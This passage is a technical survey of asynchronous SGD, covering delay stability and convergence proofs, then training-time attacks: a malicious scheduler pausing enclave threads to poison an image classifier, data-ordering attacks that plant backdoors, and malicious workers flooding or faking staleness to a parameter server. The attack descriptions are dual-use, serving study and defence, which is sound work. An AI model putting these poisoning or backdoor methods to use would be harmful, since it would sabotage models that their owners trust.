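The learning rate limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of 1, 0.1013 with a delay of 15 and 0.0952 with a delay of 16. At a learning rate of 0.1, training is therefore stable with a delay of 15 but not 16. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler condition for the same rule, α ≤ 1/(2τ), which is enough for stability but about three times stricter than necessary. With α = 0.1, it guarantees stability only up to a delay of 5.

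Training becomes very slow well before it diverges. With α = 0.1, the long-run behaviour is:

| Delay of every gradient | Distance from the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | shrinks tenfold every 22 steps |
| 3 | shrinks tenfold every 11 steps |
| 10 | shrinks tenfold every 85 steps |
| 15 | shrinks tenfold every 3,900 steps |
| 16 | doubles every 320 steps |

A delay of 3 speeds training up because 0.1 is a low learning rate for this loss, and older gradients make the steps longer. In *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness*, Yu, Chen and Poor (2024) found that in a more general model, too, a little staleness can help slightly but a lot makes training diverge. The effect depends on the product of the staleness, the learning rate and the curvature (how fast the gradient changes as the model's parameters change).

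The loss x²/2 has a curvature of 1. A model with many parameters has different curvatures in different directions, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit. If that curvature is 10, a learning rate of 0.01 acts there like 0.1 in the table. *DREAM* (2026) studies fixed delays with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and also derives its necessary conditions for stability from the direction with the highest curvature.

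The number of threads limits the constant delay a scheduler can impose. For every gradient to wait for 16 other updates, 16 other threads must have gradients under way, so the attack needs 17 threads. But 17 equally fast threads taking turns produce the same delay without an attacker, so the owner would see the training diverge and lower the learning rate.

Uneven timing is more dangerous than a constant delay, and can by itself make a normally stable training run diverge. Suppose 12 threads train with α = 0.1. If they take turns, every gradient has a delay of 11, which puts the limit for α at about 0.136, so training converges. But the scheduler could instead let all 12 threads read x = 1, pause 11 of them once they have computed their gradients, and let the last one bring the model almost to 0. If it then releases the 11 saved gradients together, they subtract 1.1 in total and leave the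 model at about −1.1, farther from the minimum than when it started. Each repetition increases the distance by roughly another 10%.

### Guarantees that allow any delay

According to the survey by Assran and colleagues, classical theory held that a method could reach a target accuracy in finite time if delays had a fixed maximum, but could only be expected to converge eventually if delays could grow without limit. More recent analyses give finite-time guarantees for arbitrary delays by counting workers instead of measuring how late their gradients are.

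Mishchenko and colleagues proved such a result for a fixed learning rate. Suppose the loss is convex, no gradient is longer than G, and the model starts within a distance B of the best solution. After K updates from n workers, the average of all the models along the way has a loss that exceeds the best possible one by at most:

3 · G · B · √(n / K)

The delays don't appear in this formula. However badly a scheduler times the updates, eight workers need at most eight times as many as one worker to get the same guarantee. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they proved that the gradients become small on average if α is at most 1/(2nL) and also stays within two limits that depend on the length of the run. In the example with 12 threads, L is 1, so α could be at most 1/24. The 11 saved gradients would then push the model away from the minimum by less than half its starting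 distance, and the attack could no longer make training diverge.

Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, dropped the assumption that gradients have a maximum length. With a fixed learning rate, the part of the training time that depends on delay grows with the square root of the product of the average and maximum delays. The average is roughly the number of workers computing at once, so this result resembles the √(τ_max · n) of Alistarh and colleagues but doesn't require convexity. Koloskova and colleagues give an example with two workers, one of which returns its only gradient at the last step. The maximum delay is the length of the run, but the average is about 2. A bound based on the maximum would guarantee only a fixed, limited accuracy, while theirs still guarantees any accuracy after enough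 steps. Large gaps between the maximum and average delays also occur in practice. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites a run with 40 workers in which the maximum delay was 1,200 and the average was 40.

Several methods do better by treating late gradients differently:

- Mishchenko and colleagues and Koloskova and colleagues reduce the learning rate for very late gradients. Neither then needs a limit on gradient length, and the maximum delay no longer matters.
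- Picky SGD, from *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays* (2021), ignores a gradient if the model has moved too far since the worker read it. In tests with various patterns of delay, it reached the target accuracy in 288 to 344 passes through the data, while ordinary asynchronous SGD needed 350 to 466.
- *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (2024) gives guarantees based on quantiles of the delay, such as the median, so a few extreme delays have little effect.
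- Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, discard every gradient with a delay of R or more. They choose R from the noise in the gradients and the desired accuracy, without needing to know how fast the workers are.

Maranjyan and colleagues' analysis lets workers slow down, stop and restart at any time. They proved that no asynchronous method can improve on their method's worst-case running time by more than a constant factor. If a scheduler pauses seven of eight threads, training continues at the speed of the eighth.

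### When the delay depends on the gradient

Most methods that ignore or shrink late gradients assume that a gradient's delay is unrelated to its content, which leaves a gap in this protection. Mishchenko and colleagues make that assumption explicitly for their delay-dependent learning rates, though their results for a fixed learning rate don't need it. They point out that the assumption can fail even in honest training, for instance when longer inputs take more time to process.

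Bäckström, Papatriantafilou and Tsigas (2019), in *MindTheStep-AsyncPSGD*, also assume that staleness and the random variation in gradients are uncorrelated. They call this realistic because delays come from computation and scheduling, while the variation comes from random draws of data. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary operating system, but a malicious one can look for signs of what each thread has drawn and schedule the threads accordingly. Maranjyan and colleagues allow almost any pattern of worker speeds but treat the speeds as given, so their proof doesn't cover a scheduler that slows a worker down because of the examples it has just drawn.

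Suppose a model has a single parameter, x. Half the training examples have gradient x − 1, which pulls x towards 1, and the other half have gradient x + 1, which pulls x towards −1. The best value of x is 0. The scheduler sees which example each thread draws and delays only the gradients that pull x towards −1.

With a fixed learning rate α, every gradient is applied in full, however late it arrives. A paused thread can't draw new examples, so with n threads the scheduler can hold back at most n − 1 gradients at a time. If α is small, the model stays close to 0.

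If the server discards gradients delayed by R or more updates, the scheduler can remove a gradient permanently, and the thread then draws a new one. Each removal occupies one thread for R updates, so the scheduler can remove at most (n − 1)/R gradients per applied update. If all the removed gradients are of the second kind, the model settles at up to (n − 1)/R instead of 0. With eight threads, that is 0.07 for R = 100 and 0.7 for R = 10, and further training doesn't correct it. Reducing the learning rate for late gradients creates a milder form of the same bias.

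Similar biases arise without an attacker. Koloskova and colleagues warn that if workers hold different data, reducing the learning rate for late gradients favours the fast workers, and the model converges to the wrong solution. In language models, for example, long texts take more computation, so their gradients tend to arrive late (Dahan, Reshef and colleagues, *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD*, 2026).

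Dahan and colleagues keep the learning rate fixed and use momentum, in this case a running average of past gradients. Each gradient enters the average with weight β(1 − β)^τ, where τ is its delay and β is a number between 0 and 1. This is the weight it would have by then if it had arrived on time. A very late gradient still counts for little, which the proof offsets with a small β when there are many workers. The proof allows delays that depend on the data but requires a limit on gradient length. In image-classification tests with five and seven workers, where better-quality images took longer to process, the method worked over a wider range of learning rates than ordinary asynchronous SGD. The delays in these tests came from a fixed simulation rather than from an opponent choosing them to do harm.

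Even with a fixed learning rate, the proof by Mishchenko and colleagues assumes that each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient at the parameters the worker read. This assumption can fail if a thread draws its examples before it reads the parameters, as in Hogwild!, and the scheduler times the read based on which examples the thread drew.

For their upper bound, Alistarh and colleagues let the scheduler see every draw, but they number the iterations by when each thread first writes to memory. A scheduler that has seen several finished gradients can therefore choose which one gets the next number, so that gradient may not be a fair sample. Leblond and colleagues found the same problem in earlier proofs.

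Most of these guarantees apply to an average over the whole run or to a model picked at random from it, whereas owners usually keep the last model. A scheduler can hold back n − 1 gradients and release them just before the owner saves the model. If the step size α is fixed and no gradient is longer than G, releasing them moves the saved model by up to α · (n − 1) · G.

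## Poisoning a model by pausing honest threads

Delayed gradients that a scheduler releases just before the owner saves the model will change the model little if the learning rate is small and the gradients point in different directions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues overcame both problems by pausing threads early in training, so that they keep the large learning rate from that stage, and by choosing which threads to pause based on the examples they have drawn. In their tests, this "asynchronous poisoning attack" reduced a trained image classifier to the accuracy of an untrained one, or made it give a chosen label almost four times as often as it should.

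### What the operating system can see

In this attack, the customer's enclave runs on Intel SGX, a security feature built into some Intel processors. The operating system schedules the enclave's threads and also manages their memory, which lets it track what they read.

Computers divide memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and the operating system can mark any page as missing. When a thread tries to access that page, the processor stops the thread and hands control to the operating system. The operating system receives the page's address, but not its contents. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 3 KB, so the page roughly identifies the image. An attacker who knows the images' labels can count how many images of each label a thread has drawn.

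The attacker therefore needs to know the labels, or at least which images share a label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider this realistic because customers often combine their private data with a public dataset, and the cloud provider may supply the public dataset.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to watch. The PyTorch example that the researchers attacked shuffles its data with a constant seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Anyone who knows the seed can work out every minibatch before training begins. Poor seeding is a wider problem. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) studied major machine-learning frameworks and found seeds based on fixed strings or the system time.

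### A learning rate from the start of training

In the PyTorch example, each worker keeps its own learning rate. The researchers started it at 0.1, cut it to 0.01 after 150 epochs (passes through the data) and to 0.001 after 250, and ended training after 350. Each worker times these cuts by its own epoch count, so a thread that sleeps through epoch 150 doesn't make them.

The simplest attack is to pause one thread while its learning rate is still 0.1 and wake it at the end of training, when the other threads' rate has fallen to 0.001. Even if the thread then reads the current parameters and computes a fresh gradient, its step is 100 times too long. With a gradient of length 1, it moves the model by 0.1 instead of 0.001. Steps of that size help early in training, but late in training the model is near a minimum and a long step overshoots it.

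The thread keeps its old learning rate after the first bad step, so the attacker can let it take several more. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data, but can't choose which mistakes the model will make.

### A minibatch with too much of one label

To steer the model towards a chosen label, the attacker waits until a thread has drawn a minibatch with unusually many examples of that label, then pauses the thread before it reads the parameters. When the thread resumes, it computes a fresh gradient from the skewed minibatch and applies it with the old learning rate.

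The skew affects the model because of how classifiers learn. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss function, the gradient for a score is:

- probability − 1, for the correct label
- probability, for every other label

SGD subtracts the gradient, so each example raises the score of its own label and lowers the others. These changes largely cancel out in a balanced minibatch but not in a skewed one.

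A simplified case shows by how much. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 − e and divides the remaining e evenly among the other nine labels. If a share s of the minibatch has the target label, the average gradient for the target's score is:

−s · e + (1 − s) · e/9 = e · (1 − 10s) / 9

This is zero at s = 0.1, the normal share. At s = 0.3 it is −2e/9, so the target's score rises on every image. Honest training includes such minibatches too, but late in training it multiplies their effect by 0.001, while the paused thread multiplies it by 0.1.

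The formula also implies that a network that was always right and completely certain would have e = 0, so skewed minibatches wouldn't change it. Real networks are never quite that certain, and a bad update makes them less certain, so the next skewed minibatch changes them more.

A single thread can't easily repeat this attack, because the next minibatch it draws will probably be ordinary. For a stronger effect, the attacker has to pause several threads, each with a skewed minibatch, and release them one after another.

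### The odds of a skewed minibatch

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs with minibatches of 64 make about 156,000 minibatches. Each image has a one in ten chance of carrying the target label. The chance that exactly m of the 64 do is:

C(64, m) · 0.1ᵐ · 0.9⁶⁴⁻ᵐ

where C(64, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 64. The average is 6.4 images. A skew of 30% means about 19, and the chance of 19 or more is roughly 1 in 99,000. The attacker can therefore expect 1.6 such minibatches in 156,000, which agrees with the one or two that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues estimate. The number is very sensitive to the threshold: with 18 images, or 28%, it rises to six, and with 20 it falls to 0.4.

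This estimate is slightly generous because it assumes that the learning rate first falls after 200 epochs, while in the experiments it fell after 150. With 150 epochs, each worker draws about 1.2 suitable minibatches on average and has a 69% chance of drawing at least one. But every worker in the PyTorch example goes through the whole dataset in each epoch, so extra workers give the attacker more chances. If four workers draw independently, the chance that at least two get a suitable minibatch in time is about 91%.

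### Releasing the thread at the end

Honest training tends to repair a bad update, so the attacker needs theirs to come after that training ends. This is easy in PyTorch's example, because the main program waits for all the workers to finish before it copies out the model. The operating system can pause one worker until the others finish, then wake it to apply its update.

The attacker must then kill that worker immediately. A worker paused at epoch 149 still has about 200 epochs left, and running them would repair the damage. In the PyTorch code, killing the worker triggers a warning, which the operating system can hide, and the main program then carries on as if training had ended normally. In an enclave, the attack works only if the training code tolerates the loss of a worker, as some large systems do to survive hardware failures.

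### Many small updates at once

Both attacks so far rely on a worker having an outdated learning rate. They fail if a parameter server holds the learning rate and the attacker can't pause one server separately from the rest, or if the workers wait for each other after every epoch. The third attack works even if every thread uses the current learning rate:

1. Wait until the learning rate has fallen to its lowest value.
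2. Pause each of N threads when it has drawn a minibatch skewed towards the target label, before it reads the parameters.
3. Let all N threads read the same parameters and compute their gradients.
4. Let all N threads apply their updates.

The attack needs skewed minibatches. Once a model has converged, ordinary minibatch gradients point in many directions and mostly cancel out. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even many stale updates of this kind made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Gradients from minibatches with the same skew are more alike, so they add up. The threads also all read the same parameters, so the later gradients don't reflect the damage done by the earlier updates.

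Skewed minibatches are plentiful because the attack can use milder skews. With minibatches of 32, a thread draws one with at least nine images of the target label about once in 300 tries, or five times per epoch. But the attacker doesn't have enough threads. At a learning rate of 0.001, matching one update made at 0.1 would take 100 perfectly aligned updates, and it takes more in practice because real gradients are never perfectly aligned.

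### Results on an image classifier

The main tests used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network. Before the attack, it classified more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 validation images correctly and assigned each of the ten labels to about 10% of them.

With an outdated learning rate and ordinary minibatches, each malicious update reduced accuracy further. It usually took several to ruin the network completely, but fewer for LeNet-5, which is much smaller.

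For the attack with skewed minibatches, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues picked out three combinations that an attacker could realistically achieve. The table gives the share of validation images that received the target label, averaged over ten runs, for three different targets:

| Target label | Minibatches of 32, 40% skew, one paused thread | Minibatches of 64, 30% skew, two paused threads | Minibatches of 128, 20% skew, four paused threads |
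|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 23.1% | 32.9% | 11.1% |
| Label 3 | 37.3% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| Label 7 | 36.4% | 36.6% | 17.3% |

The binomial formula supports the claim that these skews are realistic. Before epoch 150, a worker can expect about 21 minibatches of size 128 with a 20% skew and 1.3 of size 32 with a 40% skew. Large minibatches rarely deviate much from the average, so the attacker gets only mild skews and affects the model less. Small minibatches can be strongly skewed, but the results are noisier, and with enough attack threads the network tended to break down altogether.

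Increasing the skew made the model more biased only until the skew reached about 50%. Beyond that, the results became unpredictable, even with the small learning rate. The researchers suggest this is because training never prepares a model for such extreme minibatches. This hardly limits the attacker, who would almost never see a minibatch that skewed.

These attacks are easy to detect with clean test data. The validation set has 10,000 images, 1,000 for each label. If a model gives label 7 to 36.6% of them, at least 2,660 of those answers are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 73.4%. An owner who expected more than 90% would notice as soon as they tested the model. The attack would do more harm to an owner who trusted the enclave and skipped the test, or who had no clean data to test with.

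The attack with many small updates needed far more threads. With minibatches of 32, the researchers tried:

- 100 to 1,000 threads at a skew of 20% or 30%
- 25 to 600 threads at 40%
- 20 to 50 threads when every image had the target label

The stronger the skew, the fewer threads it took to lower accuracy from its original 93%. The attack also steered the model towards the target label, generally more so with more threads. But the version that needs the fewest threads is impossible in practice, because the probability that all 32 images in a minibatch carry the same given label is 10⁻³². A realistic attack could need hundreds of workers, and the customer normally decides the number of workers.

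### What the experiments tested

Nobody has demonstrated the whole attack end to end. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested its effect on the model in one program and its use of the enclave in another.

To measure accuracy, they trained ResNet-18 normally, saved it, and then ran code that applied the malicious updates directly to the saved model. This is a fair substitute for the first two attacks, because the honest workers have finished by the time the operating system wakes the paused thread, so the thread updates a fully trained model that no other thread is changing. The test gives a good idea of the damage a successful attack would do, but doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. It is a weaker substitute for the third attack, since it skips coordinating hundreds of threads.

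The enclave test ran on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. The researchers modified the operating system to mark all images with the target label as missing, and counted how many of them a worker requested. When the worker accessed the model, they knew its minibatch was complete. If the count was high enough, they paused the worker until the others had finished, then let it make its update and killed it. This worked, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues state in the notes to their published code that the enclave program "does not fully train a network". It drew minibatches and changed shared memory without computing real gradients.

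The researchers also had to add the scheduled learning-rate cuts to the PyTorch example. According to the notes with the attack code, FPSG-UIUC's *hogwild_pytorch*, the original kept its learning rate constant throughout training. Without the cuts, a paused thread would have no outdated learning rate for the attack to exploit. Such cuts are standard practice, so the change is reasonable, but the first two attacks wouldn't work on PyTorch's example as published. The same code includes a script that runs an attack during live training with three workers, although it only simulates the spying on memory.

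The size of the effect is also uncertain. A master's thesis from December 2019, an earlier version of the work by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, reported that the attack could raise a label's prediction rate to about twice its normal level. The paper published three months later put it at almost four times. Both used CIFAR-10 and networks that are small by current standards. ResNet-18 withstood more bad updates than LeNet-5, which might mean that larger networks are more resistant, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

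### What later work adds

No independent replication of the attack seems to have appeared by late 2026. The best support for its assumptions comes from *Controlled Data Races in Enclaves* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2023). A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Races normally depend on chance, but Chen and colleagues showed that a malicious operating system can trigger them at will in an SGX enclave. It can interrupt a thread after every instruction, which lets it line up two threads at precisely chosen points.

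They also built a tool to find such races, and it found 1,780 in eight open-source SGX programs and four toolkits for writing such programs. One was in a deep-learning program, where a second thread could replace the network that the first had just built. Programmers can fix a race like that with a lock, but lock-free SGD allows races deliberately.

Chen and colleagues also point out that the operating system can start extra threads of its own and send them into the enclave. This might help an attacker who needs hundreds of training workers. The enclave's settings cap the number of threads, though, and nobody has tried the technique on a training program.

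*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes a related attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly selected parts of a network during each training step. The attacker chooses which parts to switch off, while keeping their number at its normal level. The paper describes this attack and asynchronous poisoning as two examples of the same weakness in audits of outsourced training, which check the data and the calculations but not the choices that are supposed to be random.

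Replacing the dropout code had subtler effects than pausing threads. In one test with CIFAR-100, a set of images with 100 labels, the share of images given the target label that were labeled correctly fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy did not fall, so an owner who checked only that would miss the attack. However, the enclave's initial check should detect the replaced code, whereas pausing threads leaves the code unchanged.

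### Reordering examples instead of threads

An attacker can sabotage training by choosing the order of the examples, even on a single thread, where no updates are stale. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker inside the software that delivers the data, such as the file system or the program that draws the minibatches. All the examples are genuine and correctly labelled.

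Order matters because each step starts from where the last one ended. After one epoch, the parameters are approximately:

x_end ≈ x₀ − α · Σⱼ gⱼ + α² · Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼ · gₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of minibatch j at the starting point x₀, and Hⱼ measures how quickly that gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it runs over every pair in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j.

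Suppose two minibatches have gradients x and 3(x − 1), the model starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If the minibatch with gradient x comes first, the model stays at 0 and then moves to 0.3. In the opposite order, it moves to 0.3 and then back to 0.27, a difference of 0.03. With α = 0.01, the results are 0.03 and 0.0297, so the difference is 100 times smaller, although the model moves only ten times less. Attacks that reorder updates are therefore most effective while the learning rate is high, and the researchers confirm that these attacks need a sufficiently high rate.

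The attacker needs no access to the model. During the first epoch, it observes the training data and trains its own small model on them. After that, it sorts the data by how badly this small model does on each item, for instance from easiest to hardest.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 90.5% accuracy without interference. When the attacker moved individual images between minibatches of 32, its best accuracy was 26% to 31%, depending on the sorting method. The network reached that accuracy only in the first epoch, while the attacker was still watching. In almost all later epochs, it did no better than guessing.

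Reordering whole minibatches was much less effective. Accuracy fell to between 78% and 80% when the attacker reused the minibatches from the first epoch in every later epoch. When the attacker reordered freshly drawn minibatches in each epoch, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Most of the damage seems to come from controlling what goes into each minibatch, or from repeating the same minibatches, rather than from their order.

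A short attack can have lasting effects. One network that was attacked only during epoch 10 was still about three percentage points less accurate at epoch 100. A paused thread's bad update, by comparison, needs to be applied at the very end of training.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Attackers normally add images with the pattern to the training data. They instead searched for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of patterned images. With access to the model, this made the pattern work on 91% of test images, compared with more than 99% for the normal method. Without access, the best result was about 68%. A less conspicuous pattern worked on only 34%, even with access.

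This attacker can assemble any minibatch they like, while a malicious scheduler has to wait for a thread to draw a suitable one. An enclave can stop the reordering by choosing its own random order and checking that it receives the examples it asked for, but this doesn't stop the operating system from pausing threads. The backdoor result suggests that a scheduler could do more than favour one label if it could observe more than labels, but nobody has tested this.

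Two papers from 2026 continue this line of research. *The Order Is The Message* reports that a model learned information contained only in the order of its examples. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to disable parts of a small handwritten-digit network by choosing which 100 of the 60,000 training images came first. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. This is weak evidence, since they ran each test only once and choosing 50 images did less harm than choosing 20.

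Protecting the order of the data may make the threads easier to attack. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes calculating the random seed from the dataset, so that a dishonest trainer can't pick a convenient order. But anyone with the dataset could then predict every minibatch, and a malicious scheduler would know in advance which threads to pause.

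## What a malicious worker gains when updates arrive one at a time

Asynchrony makes it harder for a parameter server to identify and reject malicious updates, because the server has to evaluate each one separately, often after the model has changed. Asynchrony also lets a worker gain influence by sending updates more often.

### Judging a single update

In synchronous training, the server can compare the gradients from one round. Suppose nine honest workers send values between 0.8 and 1.2 and a malicious one sends −23. The average is about −1.4, but the median is still close to 1, and the −23 is easy to spot. Most defences against malicious workers rely on comparisons like this and on an honest majority.

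A server that applies each update on arrival has nothing to compare it with. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the server therefore has little basis for accepting or rejecting an update. According to *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this lack of comparison rules out the statistical tests designed for synchronous training.

The server could store recent updates and compare new ones with them. However, *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) warns that the last ten may all have come from the same malicious worker. A synchronous server can discard a second update from the same worker in one round, but repeated updates are normal in asynchronous training because fast workers finish more often.

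Honest updates also differ more from each other, because they come from different versions of the model. Suppose the loss is x²/2, the step size is α = 0.1, and a slow honest worker reads the model at x = 10. After thirty ordinary steps, x and the current gradient are both about 0.42. The slow worker then sends a gradient of 10, about 24 times the current one, and a malicious worker could send the same value.

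To correct for this, the server would have to know how the gradient changes from one version to the next. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues note in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (2018) that this change depends on the curvature of the loss. The more curved the loss, the sooner two gradients stop being comparable. A full description of the curvature takes d² numbers for a model with d parameters, or a trillion numbers for a million parameters.

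### How speed becomes influence

If the server accepts gradients of any length, one malicious update can move the model almost anywhere, and speed hardly matters. Suppose instead that the server limits every gradient to a length of C. The loss is x²/2, so honest workers send x, and a malicious worker always sends −C, which pushes x upwards. If a share p of the applied updates is malicious, x changes with each update by an average of:

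α · (p · C − (1 − p) · x)

The two pushes balance when:

x = p · C / (1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of malicious updates per honest update, so the error is proportional to the malicious worker's speed. With ten equally fast workers, one of them malicious, and C = 1, p is 0.1 and the model settles around 0.11 instead of 0. If the malicious worker sends updates nine times as often as each honest worker, p is 0.5 and the model settles around 1. The learning rate cancels out, so lowering it slows the drift but doesn't reduce the final error.

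Above p = 0.5, the model doesn't settle. Honest gradients are also limited to C, so however far x moves, honest workers pull it back with at most (1 − p) · C per update on average. The malicious worker pushes with p · C, which is larger.

A malicious worker can send updates faster than honest workers with little effort, because it doesn't have to compute gradients as they do. It can send the same made-up vector repeatedly, as fast as its network connection allows.

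This calculation leaves out a good deal:

- The loss has a curvature of 1. If the curvature is h, the error is pC/((1 − p)h) as long as the limit on length doesn't affect honest gradients. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the same lone worker at normal speed could shift the model by 11 instead of 0.11.
- Malicious updates arrive evenly over time. Cox and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows when every worker will send and can slip in an update just before or after. With α = 0.1 and C = 1, a burst of 30 malicious updates just before the owner saves the model would move it by another 3.
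- The loss has a single minimum, unlike that of a neural network.

In experiments on neural networks, malicious updates did much more damage than a small shift. Gao and colleagues trained image classifiers with asynchronous SGD and made 20% of the clients malicious. Their simulation picked the next client at random, so the malicious clients had no speed advantage. Without an attack, the classifier misclassified 12% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with ten labels. The error rate rose to 41% when malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates, and to 90% under the two strongest general attacks, which is no better than guessing. Mislabelled training data had no measurable effect on this dataset, so the harm depends on the type of attack as well as the share of malicious updates.

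### Share of updates and share of workers

Research on malicious workers usually assumes a limit on their number, such as fewer than half of all workers. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, argue that this is the wrong measure for asynchronous training, because fast workers affect the model more than slow ones. Their guarantee instead requires that malicious workers have sent less than half of all updates at every point in the run.

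The malicious share of updates can differ greatly from the malicious share of workers. In one of Dahan and Levy's tests, 8 of 17 workers (47%) were malicious, but they sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, depending on the attack. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, tested the opposite case, which they call a flooding attack. Five of their 25 clients were malicious, and those five sent a third of all updates at their initial speed and 94% when they sent 30 times as often. These attacks severely reduced the accuracy of several existing defences.

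Researchers also disagree about how much weight frequent senders should get. Dahan and Levy's server stores the latest vector from each worker and combines these vectors with a robust average that weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent. Honest fast workers have processed more data, so their vectors tend to be more accurate. In Dahan and Levy's tests, this weighting beat equal weights. But in the test with 17 workers, the malicious ones were slower on average, so weighting by updates reduced their share of the total weight from 47% to 40% or less. The same rule would increase their share if they were faster than the honest workers.

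The basic version of the method in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every worker is equally likely to send the next update, which rules out flooding. For unequal speeds, the paper suggests dividing each update's weight by the probability of its arrival. In the example with ten workers, this would bring the error back from 1 to 0.11, but the server must know how often each worker sends, and the attacker can change its own rate at any time.

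Otsuka and colleagues criticise earlier theory for avoiding the problem by assuming either a known limit on most delays or a limit on the malicious share of updates. An attacker who floods the system with updates can break both assumptions. Each malicious update adds one update of staleness to the gradients that honest workers are still computing, so the attacker can also push honest workers past a limit on staleness.

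### Why one worker can be enough

Damaskinos and colleagues proved that some restriction of this kind is necessary. They call a training method Byzantine-resilient if the true gradient at the model's parameters converges to zero with probability 1, whatever the malicious workers do. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- There is no limit on how many updates in a row the server may accept from one worker.
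- There is no limit on how long an update may be delayed.

No such method is Byzantine-resilient if even one worker is malicious.

The proof constructs a run in which the malicious worker keeps the model from ever converging. Because delays have no limit, any number of malicious gradients may arrive before each honest one, and the server can't tell in advance when the next honest update will arrive. Since the server may accept any number of updates in a row from one worker, all the updates it applies may come from the malicious worker, which can then steer the model in bad directions indefinitely. In the calculation above, this is the case where p approaches 1.

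Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch a second proof. They argue that a method without these limits could be used to get computers to agree on a value when messages can take arbitrarily long and some of the computers are malicious. This would contradict a well-known 1985 proof that such agreement is impossible. The argument is less convincing as it stands, because the 1985 proof covers only procedures that use no randomness, and SGD is random.

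The first proof works only if the server depends on its workers for information about the loss, although the theorem mentions "any" SGD scheme. A server with enough training data of its own could ignore the workers and train alone, and one with only a small trusted dataset could use it to check updates. Xie and colleagues check updates this way and prove convergence without limiting staleness, the number of malicious workers, or how many updates in a row come from one worker. Their result doesn't contradict the proof, since the attacker can't flood the trusted dataset.

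The theorem also doesn't show that limiting delays is enough. Suppose each of nine honest workers must deliver at least one update in every 1,000. A malicious tenth worker can send the other 991, or about 110 for each honest one. Damaskinos and colleagues limit how often a server accepts updates from the same workers. This restricts a fast attacker, but it also slows fast honest workers, whose speed was the reason for using asynchronous training.

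### False staleness

Many servers give stale updates less weight. Cox and colleagues describe a common form of the rule, in which the server multiplies each change to the model by a factor s(τ) that can shrink as the staleness τ grows. If the server relies on workers to report which version of the model they used, a malicious worker can claim a recent version to give its update more weight.

The rule of Zhang and colleagues divides the learning rate by an update's staleness, so a worker can gain influence by understating its staleness. When ten equally fast workers take turns, every update has a staleness of 9 and gets a weight of 1/9. If a malicious worker falsely reports a staleness of 1, its update gets a weight of 1. It still sends a tenth of the updates, but each one has as much weight as nine honest updates combined, one from each of the other workers.

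Something similar happens in synchronous federated learning, where servers often weight each client by the size of its dataset. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" in which malicious clients claim to have far more data than they have. The server can't check their claims because the data is private.

Staleness is easier to check than dataset size because the server hands out the model. Cox and colleagues' server records which version each client is training on. In Damaskinos and colleagues' system, workers send a version number with each gradient, but that number originally came from the server. A false number is therefore harmless if the server keeps its own record and uses that instead.

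The server can keep a record like this only if it gives each worker its copy of the model directly and can identify the worker when it replies. If workers read the model from shared memory, download it from a public address or pass it to each other, the server has no record of which version each one has. Xie and colleagues also warn that malicious workers can fake their identities. An attacker could then attach its update to the record of another worker that has just received a fresh copy.

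Even if the server correctly records which model version a worker received, that record doesn't show which version the worker used to compute its update. A malicious worker can fetch the latest model and immediately send an update that it prepared earlier. Based on the version fetched, the server records a staleness close to zero and gives the update full weight.

A fast attacker can therefore benefit from the rule without lying. Suppose one of ten workers is malicious and sends updates nine times as often as each of the others, evenly spaced between theirs. Its staleness is 1, while the extra updates raise each honest worker's staleness from 9 to 17. Zhang and colleagues' rule, which was designed to protect training from slow workers, then gives each honest update a weight of 1/17 and each malicious update a weight of 1. The malicious worker sends half of the updates but has 94% of the total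 weight.

### Hiding in a buffer

A buffered server can compare the updates it collects, but *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives a false sense of security. The updates in a buffer still come from different versions of the model, so a defence has to tolerate large differences between them. A malicious update can pass as honest if it differs from the others no more than a very stale honest update would.

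They first compared synchronous, fully asynchronous and buffered training with 60 clients on Fashion-MNIST, giving every client similar data. Without any attack, the updates in one round were visibly more scattered in buffered than in synchronous training. This supports their argument, but it shows only one round and doesn't measure how much harder malicious updates are to detect.

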